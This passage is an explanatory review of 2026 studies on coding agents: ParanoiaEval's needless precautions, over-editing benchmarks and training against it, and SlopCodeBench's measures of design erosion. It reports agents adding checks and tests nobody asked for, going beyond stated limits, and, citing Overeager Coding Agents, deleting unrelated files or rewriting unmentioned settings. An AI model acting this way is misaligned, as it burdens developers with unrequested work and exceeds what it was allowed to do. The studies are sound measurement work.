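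In the transfer group, the fact made no measurable difference, possibly in part because the agents took few of these precautions to begin with. Opus 5 is again the exception, as it repeated work that belonged to someone else in 59.3% of runs. Some of this work is arguably justified, since a programmer who runs all the tests before submitting a change learns of a failure sooner than one who waits for continuous integration. Some of the scores look dramatic because the counts are small. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's evidence responsiveness of −23.6% for transfer reflects violations in 20 of 150 runs with the fact and 15 of 150 without it.

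### What developers thought of the extra work

To find out whether violations bother developers, Luo and colleagues showed 800 runs to 20 of them, each with at least five years of professional experience. All 800 runs had passed the hidden tests with the fact present, and half contained a violation. Two developers rated their satisfaction with each run from 1 to 5 and decided whether they would accept the result unchanged.

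Developers gave runs without a violation an average rating of 3.85 and would have accepted 78% of them unchanged. Runs with a violation averaged 2.58, and developers would have accepted only 38% of them unchanged. Runs with a minor violation, such as one or two extra lines or one quick extra test run, averaged 3.05, while runs with a clear one, such as a new file, a fallback or a much broader set of tests, averaged 2.20. Developers objected most when an agent went beyond a stated limit (2.35) and least when it guarded against a failure that could not occur (2.72). Runs that repeated someone else's work averaged 2.64, so these developers were not persuaded that the repetition was worth the time.

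The developers had more information than a reviewer normally does. The record of each run included the decisive fact and the relevant actions, and the developers were asked to mark any action they considered unnecessary. Someone reviewing a real pull request may have to judge a check without knowing that fact. The study therefore shows that developers dislike precautions they can recognise as needless. It does not confirm or rule out the suspicion from the previous section that people who rate isolated answers during training reward code for looking careful. All the participants also came from one region.

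### How far the results apply to code

Many violations in ParanoiaEval don't appear in the finished program. An agent wastes time when it runs the tests four times, makes a backup it later deletes or asks the user to confirm a decision, but none of this adds code for the next programmer to read. The 58.7% for Opus 5 is therefore not the share of its programs that contain needless checks. Over-editing (changing more code than a repair requires) counts as a violation only when the extra code guards against the risk in question.

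The avoidance group is the most relevant to the complaint about defensive code. Judging by the descriptions of its situations, 33 of the 50 tasks concern guards in the program, such as null checks, type checks, fallbacks for unsupported versions, and locks on data that only one process writes. The others concern precautions such as making a backup before moving a file. The violation rate in this group averaged 30.2% and ranged from 12.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Opus 5.

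Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall evidence responsiveness of the eight models, 65.5%, mainly because it respected limits and user decisions, but its responsiveness in the avoidance group was 0.0%. It guarded against the failure in 28.7% of runs when the failure could happen and in the same share when it could not. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest responsiveness in this group, 41.1%. So the models responded least to facts about the program or its surroundings, which are the facts a programmer relies on when leaving out a check.

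ParanoiaEval also has no penalty for too little caution. In the `int.bit_count()` task, the note about Python 3.8 means the requested change could break another tool. But the reference solution and hidden tests are the same in both versions, so an agent that ignores the warning completes the task without a violation. An agent that never took precautions would have a violation rate of zero. Training a model on this measure alone might produce one that leaves out necessary checks, the fault Li and colleagues found in older models, or one that asks too few questions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures another danger, agents that delete unrelated files or rewrite unmentioned settings while doing harmless tasks. An agent could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

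Changing the judge changed the results only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol judged runs from eight models, including its own, so it might have favoured its own runs. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge 3,200 of the runs again. The violation rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 24.3% instead of 23.0%, and the rate for Opus 5 was 60.5% instead of 58.0%. Neither judge noticeably favoured its own family. But both used the same answer cards, so their agreement is not evidence that the experts were right about which work was necessary.

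Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, none of which Luo and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that when this model, which is later than Opus 5, implements an open-ended feature, it still sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more test files than the change warrants.

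## One-line bugs and sixty-line repairs: a study of over-editing

An agent can also do too much by rewriting code that already worked. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this over-editing in repairs that pass their tests. In their opening example, a Python function has an off-by-one boundary error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the input, convert data types, filter out missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass the same five tests, so the tests don't require the extra code.

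The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of lines inserted ranged from 2 to 60 depending on the model, so the bug doesn't require a long repair. The newest models did not always make smaller repairs than the ones they replaced.

### Damaging code on purpose

To measure how much of a repair is unnecessary, the researchers needed to know the smallest repair that would work. They therefore started with correct code, the reference solutions to 400 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one or turning `True` into `False`, and kept the damaged function only if it failed its tests. The smallest repair is to reverse these changes. Half of the functions need a change to just one token (a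 name, number, operator or bracket), and none needs changes on more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

Each model received the damaged function and a description of the problem, and returned a repaired function. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run the tests or look at other files. The study therefore measures over-editing by the models that drive coding agents, and didn't test the agents themselves.

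The request had two versions that differed only at the end. The plain version ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

### Excess edit distance

The main measure is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count it in tokens, ignore comments and formatting, and divide it by the length of the longer of the two functions. The excess is the difference between two such distances:

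excess edit distance = distance(damaged code, model's repair) − distance(damaged code, smallest repair)

Suppose a damaged function has 100 tokens and replacing one of them repairs it. The smallest repair has a distance of 1/100 = 0.01. A model replaces 10 tokens and adds 60, so its version has 160 tokens and is 70 edits away from the damaged one. Its distance is 70/160 = 0.4375, and the excess is 0.4375 − 0.01 = 0.4275. A repair as small as the reference has an excess of 0.

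The second measure, added cognitive complexity, estimates how much harder the repaired function is to follow than the original. It counts branches and loops, giving more weight to nested ones. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

To check whether the measures match programmers' preferences, the researchers asked three people with five to ten years of experience to compare 100 pairs of repairs. The repairs in each pair fixed the same function, and the model names were hidden. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Cognitive complexity matched their preferences less often, in 72.7% and 69.2% of cases respectively.

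Some bugs have more than one good repair, so a large excess is not always a fault. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79 of them. Another 17 were valid repairs that differed from the reference, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the 4 unclear cases, about 18% of the repairs were valid alternatives.

### How the models compare

The table shows nine of the models in their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

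| Model | Tests passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Tests passed, asked to keep code | Excess, asked to keep code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
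| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

In October 2025, some programmers complained that Claude wrote needless error handling and that OpenAI's models did so much less. In this study, the GPT models over-edit far more than the Claude models. Among the models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had an excess of 0.11 and GPT-5 had 0.44. Both observations can be right, because the excess covers every kind of rewriting and the programmers were describing agents working on whole projects.

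Correct fixes and small edits tended to go together across the 50 settings that Zhu and colleagues tested (a setting is a model with reasoning on or off). The seven settings with an excess above 0.3 passed 71% to 77% of the tasks, while the eight with an excess below 0.1 passed 84% to 92%. This doesn't prove that large edits cause failures, since a model may rewrite a function because it can't find the bug. Zhu and colleagues present correctness and small edits as separate qualities, and GPT-5.5 often succeeds with large edits.

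Reasoning didn't reliably help. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models tested with and without reasoning, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. Larger models didn't consistently over-edit less either. In the open Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one, although larger models in the family generally repaired more functions.

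### What the extra code does

The researchers collected 10,000 repairs by five models on an expanded set of 2,000 damaged functions. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 by the kinds of over-editing they contained, and one repair could belong to several categories.

| What the repair does | Share of the 530 largest |
|---|---|
| Adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
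| Solves the task again instead of repairing the existing solution | 63.2% |
| Changes the output, the side effects or which data the function modifies | 34.7% |
| Adds features, such as extra plotting or reporting | 23.6% |
| Adds backup resources or fixed data in case something is missing | 3.2% |

In one of these repairs, GPT-5.5 only had to correct a condition so that the function accepted numbers stored as text. It also added code to parse JSON (a common data format), handle several other kinds of input and reject infinite values. In another, the function was supposed to write each processor measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but wrote all the measurements as one JSON list, which would break any program that reads the file line by line.

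GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, the share that adds checks or fallbacks falls to 53.0%, so about 81% of GPT-5.5's largest repairs added them. Bias in the labelling probably doesn't explain the difference, because five models from different companies relabelled a sample of 500 repairs and largely agreed on this category.

The largest repairs are also unusual. In a second round, the researchers had all 8,195 passing repairs labelled, and the share with broad checks or fallbacks rose steadily with the size of the excess, from 0.1% of the smallest repairs to 67.5% of the largest. Across all passing repairs, the share was about a quarter.

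*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which also plants known bugs in working programs, reports a lower figure. In a manual inspection of repairs that passed but changed too much, 9.8% of the edits added redundant guards and 66.8% altered correct code blocks. But the models it tested were told to edit as little as possible, and the inspection wasn't limited to the largest repairs.

Such checks can also hide other bugs, as the guard in `price_with_tax` did. Another invented function from the marketplace should return the names of the `n` sellers with the highest sales, but leaves out the best one:

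```python
def top_sellers(sales, n):
    ranked = sorted(sales, key=sales.get, reverse=True)
    return ranked[1:n]
```

Deleting the `1` repairs it. An over-edited repair might look like this:

```python
def top_sellers(sales, n):
    if not isinstance(sales, dict) or not sales:
        return []
    valid = {name: amount for name, amount in sales.items()
             if isinstance(amount, (int, float))}
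    ranked = sorted(valid, key=valid.get, reverse=True)
    return ranked[:n]
```

When Ann's sales are 120 and Ben's are 950, both repairs correctly name Ben as the top seller. If an import stores Ben's sales as the text "950", the short repair raises an exception, while the long one drops Ben from the list and names Ann.

Bugs at the edges of lists led to the most rewriting. When the bug was in a slice, such as `ranked[1:n]`, the models repaired 87.4% of the functions, but with an average excess of 0.353. Wrong list indexes (0.244) and reversed sort orders (0.239) came next. The slice figure is less certain than the others, because only 3 of the 400 original tasks contained such a bug. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a wrong boundary as a missing precondition, and then treat the rest of the function as unreliable too. They didn't test this explanation, but the high pass rate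 for slices rules out the simpler one that models rewrite most when a bug is hard.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

The added request to keep the original code reduced the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. It reduced the excess in all 50 settings and lowered added cognitive complexity by 26.6% on average. The pass rate, which measures correctness, rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%, and improved in 40 of the 50 settings.

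Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, an open model, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 when the model was asked to keep the original code, 0.035 when it was asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when it was limited to three lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

The plain version's 0.195 may somewhat overstate how much a model over-edits when someone simply asks it to fix a bug, because the phrase "complete my function" in the request can suggest that something is missing. Both versions contain the phrase, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

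Other studies found that such requests help less, or not at all. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models apply changes from real pull requests to Rust functions. Asking for the smallest possible edit didn't consistently make the edits smaller. This could be because four of the five were fairly small open models, or because the tasks were real changes instead of planted bugs.

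*Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points without the instruction to edit minimally. Even with the instruction, no model exceeded 72% on programs with single-line bugs. Letting models run the tests and try again helped them pass more often but didn't make their edits more precise. Even Claude Code, with access to the tests and error messages, reached only about 50%.

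### Training a model to make smaller edits

Users have to repeat a request in every session, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, not to over-edit, using 4,141 damaged programs. They then tested it on two sets of 400 programs. One set had the same kinds of damage as the training programs, and the other had 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max` or `break` and `continue`.

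They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the smallest repair of each program.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs and trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write 16 repairs and scores each one.

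During reinforcement learning, a repair receives −0.2 if it fails the tests and 0.1 minus its excess edit distance if it passes. The perfect one-token repair from the earlier example scores 0.1, and the 160-token version scores 0.1 − 0.4275 = −0.3275. Any passing repair with an excess above 0.3, including the 160-token version, scores lower than a failing one.

As in GRPO, training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a group has four repairs. The perfect one scores 0.1, one with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05, the 160-token version scores −0.3275 and one that fails scores −0.2. The average is about −0.094. Relative to it, the four score about +0.19, +0.14, −0.23 and −0.11, so training makes the two small repairs more likely and the other two less likely.

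The last column shows the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, where the model scored 32.6% before training.

| Method | Passed, familiar damage | Passed, new damage | Excess, new damage | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
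| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the kinds of damage it had practised on. The fine-tuned model repaired fewer than half of the programs with new kinds of damage and lost much of its general coding ability. Its excess was tiny, but was measured only on the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many of these programs as the two remaining methods, with roughly half their excess, and was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. It kept most of this advantage when the researchers cut its attempts per program from 16 to eight, the number the other two methods used.

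When the researchers rewarded only correctness, with no penalty for large edits, the trained model had an excess of 0.189 on new damage instead of 0.050, and it passed slightly fewer tests.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, provide stronger evidence that rewarding correctness alone can make over-editing worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair programs. Rewarding only correctness raised the share of correct Python repairs from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. With a penalty for larger edits, the shares rose to 91.2% and 81.6%. This resembles the conjecture that pass-or-fail rewards teach models to write defensive code, although Ke and colleagues measured edit size and didn't count checks.

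Ke and colleagues' reward would also be easier to use on real bugs, because it compares the correct attempts with one another. Zhu and colleagues calculate the excess from the smallest repair, which they know only because they planted the bug. Ke and colleagues also apply the penalty only once enough attempts at a program succeed, to protect a model that is still learning to repair the program. Zhong and colleagues instead multiply a score for small changes by a score for passing the build and tests. Their training halved the size of one open model's edits.

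Supervised fine-tuning may have failed more because of these training examples than because of the method. *PAFT* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that explicitly teaches the model which parts of the code to preserve. It produced more correct repairs than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and reduced the size of edits by up to 32.6%.

To test the habit on real bugs, Zhu and colleagues gave their trained models single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of human-made bugs from Java projects. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, even though its training had used only Python. But it repaired just 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before training, so the result covers few successful repairs.

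### When a larger change is the right one

Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusions to local repairs. A new feature may require changes in many places, and a good design sometimes requires rewriting code that works. Copying the marketplace's tax formula from the listing page into the checkout, for example, would change fewer lines than moving it into a shared function.

The smallest fix for a bug can be an unnecessary check. For example, treating a seller's missing refund as 0 takes one line, while fixing the import that left it empty takes many more. A reward for small edits would therefore favour the one-line fallback, as long as the tests passed.

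Larger projects also make it harder to tell which edits are excessive. Wang and colleagues treat the length of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified as a sign of bloat. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful solutions to the same benchmark by 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All the models worked as agents in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which a reviewer may welcome. Outside the test files, the ratio was only 1.09.

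To find needless code, the researchers undid one block of changed lines at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if removing it made the program behave less like the developers' version. The agents then had the larger unneeded share, at 7.5% compared with 3.0% for the developers. This check favours the developers, because their own code is the standard.

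Of the agents' unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed what the program did in cases the tests don't cover, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. The other 11% were duplicate checks or guards that never had an effect. The method misses some needless checks. If an agent writes one directly above the line that fixes the bug, the two form a single block, and undoing that block makes the tests fail.

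The results were different on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, most of which add features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits. About 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, close to the developers' 21.5%. Models that completed more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

According to Goel and colleagues, *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that asking agents for small changes barely reduces the size of their changes to whole projects. Goel and colleagues therefore tried removing needless code afterwards. When they asked each model to justify every block of its solution and drop the ones it couldn't justify, about two thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks. Automatically removing every block that neither the project's tests nor the agent's own tests required removed 67% of the unneeded blocks. However, more than half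 of the code removed this way was needed, and 11% of the solutions no longer passed the benchmark's tests.

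## SlopCodeBench: what happens to a design when an agent keeps extending its own code

A poor design does little harm until someone has to change the program, so a benchmark that grades a single change can't measure most of the damage. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build each program in stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a specification with new requirements and extends the code it wrote earlier. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, for a total of 196 checkpoints.

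The specifications state only which commands or web requests the program must accept and what output it must produce. The agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions. Hidden tests check only the finished program's output. The agent sees a few examples in the specification, but not the tests or their results.

Every checkpoint starts a new session. The agent has its earlier code in the working directory but not the conversation in which it wrote that code, so it has to work out the design from the code alone. Nobody replaces a bad solution with a clean one between checkpoints.

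The researchers wrote the problems by hand. They dropped any that didn't test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go, so the solve rates are a poor measure of how often agents succeed at ordinary work.

### Five versions of a search tool

In one problem, `code_search`, the agent has to write a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program only has to search Python files for exact text or regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). An agent can write "python" directly into the search function and still pass every test.

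The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The agent can put an `if` for each language into the search function, or it can list the languages in one place:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python", ".js": "javascript", ".cpp": "cpp"}
```

Both versions pass the same tests, and the `if` statements are just as quick to write.

The third checkpoint introduces patterns such as `print($X)`, in which `$X` stands for any single piece of code. A text search can't reliably find where the argument ends in `print(max(a, b))`, so the program now has to parse each file into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure. Each language needs its own parser. If the whole program was built around regular expressions, much of it needs rewriting. The fourth checkpoint adds rules that select parts of the tree, and automatic replacement of the code they match.

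The fifth checkpoint adds Go, Rust and Java. Suppose the program has separate `if` statements for each language in the code that matches patterns, the code that selects parts of the tree and the code that makes replacements. The agent then has to add nine branches, and if it forgets one, the program might find Java code but fail to replace it. If the program instead keeps each language's file extensions and parser in one table, the agent only has to add three entries.

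Orlanski and colleagues show a solution in which one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It had a branch for each kind of rule and, inside the same loop, more branches for each way of finding matches.

The shortcut at the first checkpoint isn't clearly a mistake. A general system for handling languages would be needless if the program only ever searched Python, and the agent can't know what comes next. The specification does contain a hint, since every rule has a list of languages, although "python" is the only permitted entry. The second checkpoint is a better time to reorganise, because the program then has to support more languages and is still small.

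### Two measures of bad code

Tests don't measure design, so the benchmark needs another way to score it. Sebastian (2026) argues in *If coding is solved, what now?* that judging sloppiness often takes human taste, and that the usual substitute, asking another model, rarely works. Orlanski and colleagues calculate two scores directly from the code.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern:

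verbosity = lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both / all lines

If 200 lines of a 1,000-line program match a pattern, 150 are duplicates and 30 are both, verbosity is (200 + 150 − 30)/1,000 = 0.32. The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns. This fragment from a `code_search` solution contains an unnecessary check:

```python
if not matches:
    continue
match_list.extend(matches)
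```

The last line adds the new matches to a list. If there are none, it adds nothing, so the program would behave the same without the first two lines.

Some of the rules are minor. One, listed on Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *SlopCode Bench*, flags `a < b and b < c` where Python allows `a < b < c`. A high score can therefore come from many lines that do little harm.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, decision points plus one) and its length:

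mass = complexity × √lines

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run` | 25 | 100 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| `load` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `report` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only `run` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 250/290 = 0.86.

Now suppose an agent splits `run`, which has 24 decision points, into four functions with 6 decision points and 25 lines each. Each has a complexity of 7 and a mass of 35. No function has a complexity above 10 any more, so erosion falls from 0.86 to 0, although the program still has 24 decision points.

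Whether the program has improved depends on how the agent split the code. If one new function reads the options, another opens the files, another finds matches and the last prints them, a programmer can understand and test each one separately. If all four change the same variables and only work in a fixed order, the programmer still has to read them together and now has to jump between them, but erosion is 0 in both cases.

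The threshold also makes the score jump. A function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, but adding one more `if` makes its entire mass count. A long, flat list of simple cases counts as eroded even if it is easy to read. Erosion also doesn't measure how functions depend on one another, which is a large part of architecture.

SlopCodeBench's erosion score can conflict with other measures of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared how two architectures held up under repeated changes by agents, and its estimates for the erosion score pointed in the opposite direction from its main results.

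### More features and bigger functions

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in their developers' own harnesses. In the basic prompt, they asked for a program that fully meets the specification, without mentioning quality. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%).

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on this measure in November 2026 with 16.3%, which is three more checkpoints. The table combines results from the paper and the leaderboard. A model's effort setting, where shown, controls how much it reasons.

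| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
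| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because they include the tests from all earlier checkpoints. If an agent gets one unusual case wrong at the first checkpoint and never corrects it, none of its later checkpoints count as solved. The second column leaves out the old tests. The third covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example, where the best models succeed about 70% of the time. So the typical agent produces a program that mostly works but fails on some details.

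Results worsened as the programs grew. Averaged over the runs in the paper, agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones, while the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Bad design may have contributed, but later checkpoints also tend to require harder features. In `code_search`, for example, matching syntax trees is harder than matching text.

The code also got worse by both measures. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. A larger program would have more complex functions anyway, so the rise in erosion is better evidence of decline because erosion is a share.

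One function shows how this happens. In a problem called `forge`, the agent builds a command-line tool that manages several kinds of resources. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a `main()` function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13. It used `argparse`, Python's standard library for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint `main()` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had removed `argparse` and was reading the options by hand, in this manner:

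```python
if option == "--role":
    if i + 1 >= len(argv):
        fail("--role needs a value")
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif option.startswith("--role="):
    role = option.removeprefix("--role=")
    i += 1
```

The two branches handle two ways of typing the same option, `--role admin` and `--role=admin`, both of which `argparse` accepts automatically. The agent repeated the pattern for seven options, creating 21 decision points, when one shared function could have handled them all. Below this, the agent wrote a long chain of `if` statements for seven kinds of resource, and each kind had its own chain for commands such as "create" and "list".

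Complexity rose at each of the eight checkpoints. An agent that has to add one option can copy the block above and change the name, which is quick and unlikely to break anything. After seven such additions the function is very hard to follow, even though the agent never had to make a large, obviously bad decision.

Copying also explains most of the rise in verbosity. Over the course of a run, duplication nearly doubled, while wasteful patterns per line hardly increased. In a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski calls leading agents "lazy patchers" that copy and paste instead of reorganising.

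Not every agent fails in this way. In a later post, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both wrote huge functions, but Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex created too many abstractions (general-purpose layers of code). The paper's verbosity scores hardly reflect this difference, at 0.44 for Opus 4.6 and 0.46 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

More reasoning seems to reduce erosion. When Opus 5.5 ran at extra high instead of medium effort, its erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but each checkpoint cost $4.17 instead of $0.99, and a slightly smaller share of checkpoints passed all tests. GPT-6 Astra's erosion also fell, from 0.70 to 0.56. Newer models don't reliably write less eroded code than older ones. At extra high effort, GPT-6 Sol had an erosion of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard doesn't yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

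### Comparison with 473 human projects

Human projects also deteriorate, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks with up to two million lines of code. They scored the latest version of each project and followed its history through up to 30 randomly chosen commits (saved changes).

| | Human projects | Agents |
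|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |

A step is one checkpoint for agents and one sampled commit for human projects. Average erosion in the human projects varied little with popularity. It was between 0.32 and 0.37 in all four groups, from projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars to those with over 10,000.

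The averages are hard to compare because the programs are so different. The agents' programs are new and small, and in a small program one large function can account for most of the mass, as `run` did in the example above. In a project with thousands of functions, a function of the same size would barely change the score. Many of the benchmark's problems also require command-line tools, which need code that chooses between commands, while a scientific library may have nothing similar. And people still maintain the human projects, so the sample leaves out any that programmers abandoned because the code had become unmanageable.

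The rates per step are even less comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features while a commit may correct one line. Erosion rose about five times as fast per step for agents, but this figure would change if each step added the same amount of code.

The size of the steps has less effect on how often erosion rose between the first version and the last. On that measure, the gap between 77% for agents and 53% for human projects does suggest that agents' code deteriorates more consistently. The gap for verbosity is small. A fairer comparison would have programmers solve the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, or would use human projects from when they were as small as the agents' programs.

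A high score can also result from a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it implements each family of models separately and these implementations repeat much of the same code.

Some recent human commits probably contain AI-written code, which would make the human baseline look worse. The effect seems small, because erosion typically rose by only 0.014 in the 321 projects with enough commits from before and after January 2024.

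### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code. The anti-slop prompt asked the agent to keep its code clean and avoid "god functions" (functions that do everything). It also listed faults to minimise, including needless defensive checks, heavy nesting and long chains of `if` statements. The plan-first prompt asked the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then reorganise it. This prompt included the same list of faults, so it didn't test planning alone.

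The table shows the results for three models. Erosion and verbosity are averages over all checkpoints.

| Model and prompt | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
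| GPT-5.4, basic | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5, basic | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts reduced erosion and verbosity for every model, and the anti-slop prompt reduced them more. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for human projects.

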